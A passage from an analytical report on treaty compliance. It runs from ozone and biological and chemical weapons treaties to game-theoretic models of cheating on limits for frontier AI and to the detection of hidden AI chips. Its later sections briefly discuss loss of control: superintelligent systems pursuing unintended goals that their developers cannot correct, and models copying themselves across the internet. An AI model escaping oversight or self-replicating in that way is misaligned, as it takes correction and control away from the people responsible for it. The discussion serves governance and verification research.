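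The substitutes were cheap partly because governments had made them worth developing. DuPont had largely stopped its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it when regulation looked likely again. A replacement that costs more than CFCs has few buyers while CFCs are legal. The treaty guaranteed that buyers would appear on a known date. Companies that had no stake in CFCs also started looking for substitutes. In January 1988, four months after the signing, the telephone company AT&T announced a solvent made from citrus peel that could replace CFCs for cleaning circuit boards.

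*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, a statistical study of about 30 countries over 13 years, gives the sceptics a little support. It found that countries' CFC production tended to rise with income up to about $16,000 a person, in 1986 dollars, and then fall, so rich countries might have cut production anyway. But it also estimated that without the treaty world production would have tripled over fifty years, because poorer countries would have kept expanding theirs. That estimate is risky because it projects 13 years of data half a century ahead, though it fits Barrett's view that the treaty mattered most for countries that would not have cut production on their own.

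Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, shows what happened when substitutes were worse. Developed countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, except where there was no practical alternative. American strawberry and tomato growers said they had none, and the United States obtained an exemption for 2005 equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. The trade restrictions were the same as for CFCs, so the sceptics are right that such restrictions could not make up for a missing substitute. But the exemptions had to be renewed and shrank over the following decade as growers found alternatives, which suggests the treaty kept pressure on them to look.

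## Does the Biological Weapons Convention show that a ban can hold without enforcement?

Members of the Montreal Protocol could threaten outsiders with a loss of trade. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no trade measures, inspectors or penalties, yet it has been in force since 1975 and had 189 members by September 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). No government now admits to having biological weapons. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings since 2006, calls this an underlying success. He argues that the treaty played a major part in keeping the weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. But the Soviet Union, which helped negotiate the treaty, secretly broke it on an enormous scale for about 17 years.

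### What members can do about a violation

The ban covers germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It depends on purpose because the same organism can have legal and illegal uses. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN disarmament office (UNODA). All members must cooperate with any investigation the council starts, but a permanent member of the council can veto an investigation. Both procedures are also vague. The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) points out that members have never spelled out what the treaty's references to the Security Council and the UN Charter involve.

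Members have rarely used either procedure. In 1997 Cuba called a consultative meeting to accuse the United States of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft, and the meeting could not settle the matter. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, and made the first complaint to the Security Council under the treaty. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten Council members abstained. Most governments thought the accusation baseless, but a well-founded complaint against any of the five permanent members could end the same way.

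Since 1987, members have also been expected to send each other annual reports on subjects such as their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. There is no penalty for failing to send a report, and in most years fewer than half of members have sent one. The treaty's support unit opened with three staff, while the organisation that monitors the ban on chemical weapons has about 500.

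The chance of detection and the loss from getting caught are therefore both very low. If a violator has a 5 percent chance of getting caught in time and would then lose 20 units, the treaty deters it only if successful cheating would gain it about 1 unit or less. A ban like this can hold only if most states have little use for the weapon or have other reasons not to want it.

### Why states signed

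The United States did not want biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, more than two years before the treaty opened for signature. Disease spreads slowly and unpredictably, depends on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. It worried mainly that poorer countries might acquire biological weapons as a cheap substitute for nuclear ones, and a treaty could help prevent that. Britain, which had proposed the ban in 1968, had given up its own offensive programme in the 1950s.

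For both countries, the treaty was therefore shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, since it required almost nothing that they were not already doing. This also explains why they accepted it without inspections. When Britain made its proposal, it said that verification was not then technically possible. The Nixon administration saw little need for verification because it expected to lose little if another country cheated.

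There was also a strong norm against biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and many people regarded deliberately spreading disease as especially repugnant. The US Senate approved the BWC unanimously in December 1974.

The norm covered chemical weapons too, but governments treated them very differently from biological ones. Armies had used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War, and the superpowers still kept tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents. Negotiators separated the two bans because they could not agree on how to verify a chemical one, and the chemical ban took another two decades. States accepted an unverified ban on biological weapons, which they valued less, but held out for inspections in the chemical ban. The BWC's long life is therefore poor evidence that an unverified ban would have worked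 for chemical weapons.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet government valued biological weapons more than the American government did. Around the time it ratified the treaty, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose stated purpose was to make vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, later said that more than 60,000 people worked in the whole Soviet programme at its peak in the late 1980s. They worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was meant to produce about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in under a year if war came.

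In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and gave the same answer when the United States asked for an explanation under the treaty's consultation clause. Some American scientists believed this for years. In the early 1990s a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

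The West learned the scale of the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat began. Alibek left for the United States in 1992. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) takes the case as evidence that relying on states to report on themselves is dangerous.

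But the United States had publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty as early as 1984, and had done little about it. After Pasechnik defected, the American and British governments privately raised the matter with Gorbachev, because they also needed his help with arms cuts and German reunification. Neither took it to the Security Council. In 1991 the Soviet government let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied any weapons work.

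President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's facilities, but the visits stopped in the mid-1990s, and the Russian military never opened its laboratories to the inspectors. In recent years the US State Department has assessed that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. No country ever imposed a serious penalty for the largest known breach of the treaty.

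The lack of inspections may even have encouraged the breach. Alibek said that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were secretly doing the same. Nixon had in fact ended the American programme, but the treaty gave Soviet officials no way to check.

### Iraq

Iraq signed the treaty in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, when the UN demanded it after the Gulf War, so the weapons Iraq built in the 1980s mainly illustrate the participation problem. By the time of the war, it had filled about 160 bombs and 25 missile warheads with anthrax, botulinum toxin or aflatoxin, a poison made by mould.

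Hiding the programme after 1991 was a clearer breach. UN inspectors in Iraq had far more power than any arms treaty gives, including the right to go anywhere without notice. They visited the main production plant, Al Hakam, in 1991, but Iraq said it made animal feed. Iraq did not admit to the programme until July 1995, after the inspectors found that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. In August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq also admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents. The inspectors had the plant blown up in 1996.

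Even inspectors with exceptionally intrusive powers needed four years to expose a programme in a defeated country, and trade records helped them more than their early visit to the plant.

### How much did the treaty do?

Biological weapons might have stayed rare without a treaty. The United States gave them up before it was obliged to, and most countries had neither the expertise to make them nor an obvious use for them. But low military value cannot fully explain their rarity, because the Soviet Union and Iraq both thought the weapons worth having. So did South Africa, a member of the convention since 1975, whose apartheid government ran a secret programme in the 1980s.

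Fear of retaliation is a better explanation for why states didn't use biological weapons than for why most didn't build them. Iraq did not use its germ bombs against American forces in 1991, and some Iraqi officials later said they had feared a nuclear response. The same fear had not stopped Iraq from filling the bombs. A government worried about retaliation may even want biological weapons as a deterrent.

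The number of programmes is also too uncertain to show a clear effect. In the 1990s American officials often said that about a dozen countries had biological weapons or were trying to get them, more than when the treaty began. In recent reports, the State Department assesses that two countries, Russia and North Korea, have programmes, and it raises doubts about others. Better intelligence may explain some of the decline, as may greater caution among analysts, particularly after the United States went to war in 2003 over Iraqi weapons that no longer existed.

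The treaty did make it harder to keep biological weapons openly. The Soviet Union had to disguise a huge military programme as a pharmaceutical business, and the treaty gave Western governments grounds to demand an explanation. If the Soviet Union had built its arsenal openly, the United States might have restarted its own programme, and other countries might have followed. The treaty plausibly helped prevent this, but its effect is hard to measure.

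The treaty also survived the Soviet breach because the breach did little to change the military balance. Even with Soviet anthrax, the United States could still destroy Soviet cities with nuclear weapons, so it could tolerate the violation, much as it could have tolerated a few extra Soviet warheads. Staying in an unverified treaty would have been far harder if the hidden weapon had given Moscow a decisive advantage.

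Members of the BWC would have more to gain from cheating if biological weapons became more precise or easier to make, and the treaty has no penalty that could rise in response. In August 2026 the Brazilian diplomat chairing talks on strengthening the treaty warned that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

### Why the inspection plan failed in 2001

The Soviet and Iraqi revelations persuaded members to try to add verification. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories, allowed visits to them, and created a body to investigate suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

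Drug companies feared that inspectors could learn trade secrets, such as how to grow a valuable strain of bacteria. The US government also had biodefence work to protect. A few weeks after the rejection, *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment. The government said this work was defensive and therefore legal, but other countries might not have believed it.

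The third dispute was over export controls. Rich countries coordinate their restrictions on biological equipment through an informal club called the Australia Group. Iran and several developing countries argued that members of the convention in good standing should not face such restrictions, while the United States feared that the protocol would weaken the controls.

The United States reasonably doubted that inspections would work. Suppose a country has 1,000 plants with suitable equipment, one of which makes weapons, and inspectors visit 20 plants a year at random. If they recognise a weapons plant on half of their visits to one, they have a 1 percent chance of finding it each year and about a 10 percent chance over ten years. Inspectors would have been far more likely to expose the overloaded missiles in the New START example.

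Supporters of the protocol replied that it could be useful without detecting every violation. Declarations would have given intelligence agencies something to compare with their own evidence, as Iraq's import records did, and a violator would have had to keep its story consistent for years. Even a modest chance of detection might deter a government that saw limited value in the weapons. But it probably would not have deterred the Soviet Union. Companies and laboratories open to inspection would also have carried the burden of inspections whether or not anyone was cheating.

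The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a more general explanation for why such agreements are hard to reach. In Daley's summary, the difficulty depends on how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. A missile silo is easy to recognise from a satellite and has no civilian use. A fermenter, the steel tank in which factories grow microbes, can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

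When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to tell them apart, and if the technology is also widespread in industry, this exposes many legitimate secrets. That worsens the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe between detecting violations and revealing too much. Chips for advanced AI pose some of the same difficulty, since one data centre can run both permitted and forbidden work.

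Daley does not think the protocol failed because of the technology alone. The disputes over business secrets, biodefence and exports were ordinary politics, and another American government might have accepted the draft or bargained for a weaker one. The Bush administration was also sceptical of treaties in general, and withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty soon afterwards. But Vaynman and Volpe's argument helps explain why opponents had such strong objections.

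### The talks since 2022

For two decades after 2001, members held regular meetings but did not negotiate on verification. In December 2022 they set up a working group to discuss ways to strengthen the treaty, including verification. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block its report, and by late November 2026 it had not adopted one.

By the end of August, the members had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure somewhat overstates their progress, because agreement on individual paragraphs lapses if members do not accept the whole draft. The remaining text included some of the hardest questions. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the plan in recent sessions, and the United States questioned language about making verification "legally-binding".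 NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that members also remained deeply divided over export controls, one of the issues that had divided them in 2001.

The draft would create one body to advise members on new science and another to coordinate help for countries that want to use biology peacefully. It would set up a further working group on verification. So even if members adopted the whole report at the final session, due on 7–11 December 2026, they would still have no inspectors. A review conference would then have to take up the recommendations in 2027.

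Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". A few delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and so could cover investigations of suspected attacks. But the protocol does not ban possession, so this would not help much with a hidden stockpile.

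President Trump had seemed to offer a way forward in September 2025, when he told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* noted that this seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition. Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) urged members to use the political opening rather than dwell on the details.

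Software can only analyse the information that governments let it have. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI could help members collect, compare and interpret information, but could not create a verification system without their agreement. For example, AI might flag a suspicious import of growth medium, but somebody would still need the right to visit the factory.

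### The chemical weapons comparison

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has most of what the BWC lacks. Its 193 members must declare any chemical weapons they have and any factories that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations. By 2023 they had verified the destruction of all the chemical agents that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, most of it Russian or American.

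Like the Montreal Protocol, the treaty bars members from trading certain chemicals with countries outside it, which Revill and colleagues call a potent economic incentive.

Chemical plants also have civilian and military uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial exception to Vaynman and Volpe's argument. One reason may be that chemical weapons are easier to count than biological ones. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent for a large attack, and making it requires particular ingredients that inspectors can track. Bacteria multiply, so a government can destroy its stock, keep a vial and grow more later. The American chemical industry also supported the treaty and helped design its inspections, partly because it did not want to lose export markets.

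The Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection, which any member can demand at a suspicious site in another member state. Inspectors can set out at as little as 12 hours' notice, and Wasil and colleagues stress that the accused state cannot refuse. Yet no member has ever requested one. A government that sends inspectors to the wrong building clears its opponent and embarrasses itself. Even a correct accusation may reveal how the government knew where to look, and any request may prompt a challenge in return.

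It took the threat of force to get Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors then gave outsiders a way to check what Syria handed over. In August 2013 Syrian forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus, killing more than 1,400 people by the American count. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia then helped arrange a deal under which Syria joined the convention. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed.

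But Syria had not declared everything, and its forces continued to use chemical weapons. Inspectors found gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and in 2023 the OPCW said it still could not consider it accurate and complete (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). Russia used its Security Council veto to protect the Syrian government, including by ending a UN-backed investigation into who had carried out the attacks. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017, and again in 2018 with Britain and France.

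In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never imposed before. Losing its vote was unlikely to persuade a government fighting for its survival to give up a useful weapon.

Inspectors found the hidden weapons only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government opened sites that Assad had concealed, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. The OPCW's executive council restored Syria's voting rights in July, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). In August, inspectors watched the destruction of 42 of the bombs.

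## Would cheating on an AI limit pay more than cheating on earlier treaties?

The chemical bombs that Syria hid from inspectors helped its government fight rebels but gave it no power over the United States or Russia. A secret AI project might give a country that kind of power if it produced superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system yet, so governments have to guess what it would be worth. Their guess sets *G*, the gain from cheating, and the larger *G* is, the better detection has to be.

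### What would a lead be worth?

Suppose a government expects any lead in AI to be temporary, because rivals will soon copy the leader's methods or steal its models. Cheating would then bring it some months of faster growth and perhaps an edge in cyberattacks. If those gains are worth 100 and it would lose 50 if caught, the government complies when the chance of getting caught in time exceeds two thirds.

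If the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others permanently, *G* might be 1,000. With *L* still at 50, the chance of getting caught in time would have to exceed 95 percent to deter cheating, compared with 9 percent for extra warheads under New START and 91 percent under a ban on all nuclear weapons. A penalty heavy enough to raise *L* to 1,000 would lower the threshold to 50 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody can measure the stakes.

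The 95 percent figure also assumes that an undetected secret project would succeed. If leaders thought it had only a one in ten chance of producing superintelligence, the expected gain would be 100 and the threshold would fall back to two thirds.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it. The same year, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes both men and sets out two conditions for them to be right. AI would have to improve so fast that rivals could neither catch up nor intervene, which might happen if AI systems took over AI research. The leading state would also have to be able to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, for example by finding their submarines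 or building a near-perfect missile defence.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Fearon doubts nuclear weapons would become useless, because states could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other sceptics expect espionage to erase any lead. Soviet spies stole key information from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, despite heavy security. Permanent dominance is possible, but a lead could be temporary if either of Katzke and Futerman's two conditions failed.

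### When both sides would rather hold back

Superintelligence might also harm the state that built it. Many researchers worry about loss of control, in which a system pursues goals that nobody intended and its developers can no longer stop or correct it. Suppose a state gains 1,000 from a superintelligence it can control and loses 5,000 from one it can't. If *q* is the chance of losing control, the expected gain is 1,000(1 − *q*) − 5,000*q*, or 1,000 − 6,000*q*, which is zero when *q* is one in six. If *q* is 10 percent, cheating is still worth 400, and deterring it takes an 89 percent chance of detection. If *q* is 20 percent, cheating is worth −200, so the state does better by complying even if nobody is monitoring it.

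Expert estimates of the risk fall on both sides of the one-in-six break-even point. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe in 2023, and Amodei has given 10 to 25 percent for a civilisation-scale disaster. The break-even point depends on how bad leaders think losing control would be. If they put the loss at 1,000 instead of 5,000, it rises to one half.

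A state that would rather not build superintelligence may still build it if it expects its rival to. Suppose the risk of losing control is 20 percent whoever builds it, and both states lose 5,000 if that happens. A state dominated by the other loses 1,000. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The table gives the expected value for state A, then for state B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
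| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −1,800, −200 |
| **A races** | −200, −1,800 | −1,000, −1,000 |

A does best by doing whatever B does. Game theorists call this an assurance problem or trust dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, A cheats even if it is certain that B will comply, but in an assurance problem with these payoffs, A holds back if it is more than 80 percent sure that B will too. Inspections would then mainly reassure each side about the other, and penalties would matter less.

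Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China face a problem of this kind. They argue that the assumptions behind a race are also reasons to avoid one. If superintelligence could overpower any military, losing control of it would endanger the state that built it. The rapid progress needed for dominance would also leave little time to learn how to control it, and a rival might go to war to stop the project. Even if the project succeeded, it would give enormous power to the few people in charge, which could end democracy in the United States.

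They claim that a "non-negligible" chance of these disasters is enough to make both countries prefer restraint. That seems too strong, since in the example above a state facing a 10 percent risk would still gain by racing alone. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. On that reasoning, an agreement would have to cut the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent before the United States would hold back.

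Competition itself may create much of the risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build a powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Suppose there are two teams, each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, neither knows its own capability or its rival's, and skipping precautions can matter as much as skill. Each team then takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, both take full precautions and the risk falls to zero.

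The teams can become less safe when they know more about each other. If the two hostile teams can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts more corners on safety. The model does not include agreements, but this result raises a difficulty for arms control, because an inspector who confirms that a state is complying may also learn how close the race would be if the agreement collapsed.

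The model also suggests that fear of losing control may not prevent cheating. A state that cheats while its rival complies has nobody to race against, so it could take more care. If that cut its risk from 20 percent to 10 percent, cheating would again be worth 400. But a secret project would have to finish before anyone discovered it and could not ask outside researchers to check its work, so it might be no safer than an open race.

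*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states that can choose to pause, and for which losing control can be worse than losing the race. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, its formulas imply that both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face an assurance problem, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. Both race over a smaller range than the simpler calculation above suggests, partly because a state that pauses in this model can still win safely later.

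If one state is ahead, it may pause while the trailing state races, because cutting corners is the trailing state's best chance of winning. The trailing state may therefore be more tempted to cheat. The leader may be less willing to join at all. Daley points out that a state expecting its lead to become permanent has no reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rival.

### What do Washington and Beijing believe?

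*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues similarly think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They acknowledge that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead. A seven-month lead matters little if progress is gradual, but it could become permanent if AI systems began improving themselves within weeks.

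President Trump appears to think AI offers a large prize and poses a modest risk. Rendall and colleagues note that he has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he called the technology "almost completely good" and rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He has also claimed that the United States leads the world in "superintelligence", but his administration uses that word to mean AI in general, so the claim does not mean he thinks machines have already surpassed humans. His government has also let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with believing that the winner will dominate the world.

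President Xi sounds more cautious. He said in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He has also called for it to be "always under human control", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously racing to superintelligence, at least in public. But the head of China's Alibaba has announced a plan to develop it, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Xi's words are also weak evidence of what he believes about the danger, because a country that is behind benefits if the country ahead slows down.

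The two governments share some concerns about AI. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but they did not put this in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The governments are also setting up a channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings while the countries continued to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government could support all of this without believing that superintelligence might destroy it.

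Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and the network of AI safety institutes that governments agreed to create the following year. Both steps came before Trump returned to office, and Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited". The United States now seems closer to the prisoner's dilemma than to the assurance problem, while China's position is harder to judge.

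### Why a trained model cannot be dismantled like a missile

After the Soviet Union destroyed a missile under the INF Treaty, it would have needed a factory to replace it. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it to another country in about 13 minutes. A government can delete the file in front of inspectors, but the inspectors cannot prove that no copy exists elsewhere.

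Detection therefore has to come before the violator finishes training and copies the model. After that, Daley writes, detection provides information but no warning. The violator keeps its gain, so with *G* at 1,000 and *L* at 50, even certain discovery would not deter it. A state with superintelligence might also resist punishment, which would make *L* even smaller.

The copies need chips to run, so other states could limit how much work the model did if they could shut down the violator's data centres. But running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model, so they would have to find much smaller facilities. If the developers had lost control of the model, it might also spread copies of itself over the internet, as Rendall and colleagues warn. The government could then be unable to undo its violation even if it wanted to.

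### How AI compares with the earlier cases

The entries for AI in this table are more speculative than the others, because no such agreement exists.

| | US–Russian nuclear limits | Nuclear non-proliferation | Montreal Protocol | Biological weapons ban | Limit on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain from cheating** | Small on top of a large arsenal | Large for a threatened state | Modest savings | Small for most states | Moderate, enormous or negative, depending on beliefs |
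| **Visibility** | High for silos, lower for warheads | High at declared sites, low at hidden ones | Good for total emissions, patchy for their source | Low | High for large data centres, low for what they compute |
| **Breakout time** | Months, with limited effect | Weeks to years | No sharp breakout | Months or less with suitable plants | Unknown, perhaps months |
| **Substitutes** | Permitted weapons | Protection by an ally | Good for most uses | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Existing AI for many uses, none for dominance |
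| **Ability to exclude outsiders** | Low | Moderate, through supplier controls | High, through trade bans | Low | Possibly high while few firms make advanced chips |
| **Reversibility** | High | Partial, since expertise remains | High but slow | Partial, since a vial can restart a stock | Low once someone copies the model |

Breakout time is the least certain entry for AI, because nobody knows how many training runs or how much more research it would take to get from today's systems to superintelligence. A large training run takes weeks or months, plus construction time if the state doesn't already have a suitable data centre. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned for a site using a gigawatt of power would take 12 months.

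Some governments may be less tempted to cheat if they have substitutes for the banned AI systems. A state that mainly wants better medicine and faster growth might get much of what it wants from the systems an agreement allows, as countries did from the replacements for CFCs. The allowed systems would be much less useful to a state that wants military dominance.

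## Could cheating on an AI limit be detected in time?

Inspectors would have to find a forbidden AI project before it trained and copied its model, so most proposals concentrate on the chips it would need. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that chips are physical objects, so governments can control them more easily than data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of an AI system. A large cluster of chips also needs a lot of electricity and cooling, which outsiders may notice.

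### Known, new and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that inspectors must monitor any collection of chips large enough to break the agreement. Inspectors therefore have to make sure that nobody uses known chips for forbidden work, follow new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre, and find hidden chips. The eight proposals they compare focus mostly on known chips. But as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

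Inspectors can monitor known chips one by one, even if breaking the rules takes only a few. If they can't tell what a data centre is doing, they can have its power cut. New chips are fairly easy to track because only a few companies make them. Hidden chips are harder to find, because inspectors have to search a whole country for them and smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, tried to locate the world's largest AI data centres from public sources such as building permits, company documents and satellite images. The sites it found hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A government could find many more, since Epoch looked only for large sites and had no spies or legal powers. Epoch also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, though not always to a building. Koopmanschap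 and Barten think investigators could also trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 H100-equivalents. Sites of that size usually have large cooling plants that look out of place on a small building. Smaller sites use the same kinds of equipment as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program for recognising data centres found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

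Four sites are very few, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government tried to, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a secret facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to hide.

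They also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. A government can find a company's undeclared chips through sales records, tax records and police searches, but these methods are of little use to outsiders if the government itself is hiding the chips. Outsiders would then depend on spies and defectors, as they did with the Soviet biological weapons programme, and a secret AI project might employ far fewer people than that programme.

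If inspectors tracked every new chip, the search for hidden chips would at least get no harder, because the hidden stock could not grow and would slowly shrink as old chips failed.

### How small a cluster would inspectors have to find?

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, have drafted an agreement that would require a very thorough search. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

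If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second, about half an H100's top speed at a common precision, 16 chips would need about four years to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume a less precise number format that doubles the speed. Few developers would wait even two years for a model of that size. But 10,000 chips, even at the slower speed, would reach the limit in about 2.3 days.

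Inspectors are unlikely to discover a run that short before it ends. If they need six months on average to find a secret site, the timing model described earlier gives them about a 1 percent chance of finding it in 2.3 days. If the violator also has to spend four months building the site, and the construction is as easy to spot as the finished building, the chance of finding it before the run ends rises to 49 percent. Inspectors therefore need to look for the chips and the building, not just the training run.

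A much smaller site could also break the limit, given more time. About 63 chips running for a year would reach 10^24 FLOP, and satellites have little chance of finding so few. Inspectors would have to rely mainly on chip records and informants.

Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ban at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need more than six years to reach that, so a violator who wanted to reach it sooner would have to build a larger site, which satellites could probably see. But a limit of 10^27 would also allow much more capable systems. Scher and colleagues prefer a low limit because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take.

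Their limit is so low that between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed it by mid-2025. One of them, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The low limit makes small violations harder to detect but also less urgent, because a single run just above it would probably gain a violator very little. Inspectors who discovered such a run a few months late might still have time to stop something worse.

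The draft is weaker on post-training, in which developers train an existing model further. Many powerful models are already free to download, and no agreement could recall them, so Scher and colleagues would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP. But 16 chips, too few to require monitoring, could reach that limit in about 145 days at the speed assumed here, or 73 days at theirs.

### What happens when algorithms improve?

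A compute threshold limits computation as a stand-in for what the trained system can do, but the relationship between the two changes as researchers find better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, it would be 1/27 of today's level after three years, and the 16 unmonitored chips that now need four years to train a model at the limit could train an equally capable one in about 54 days.

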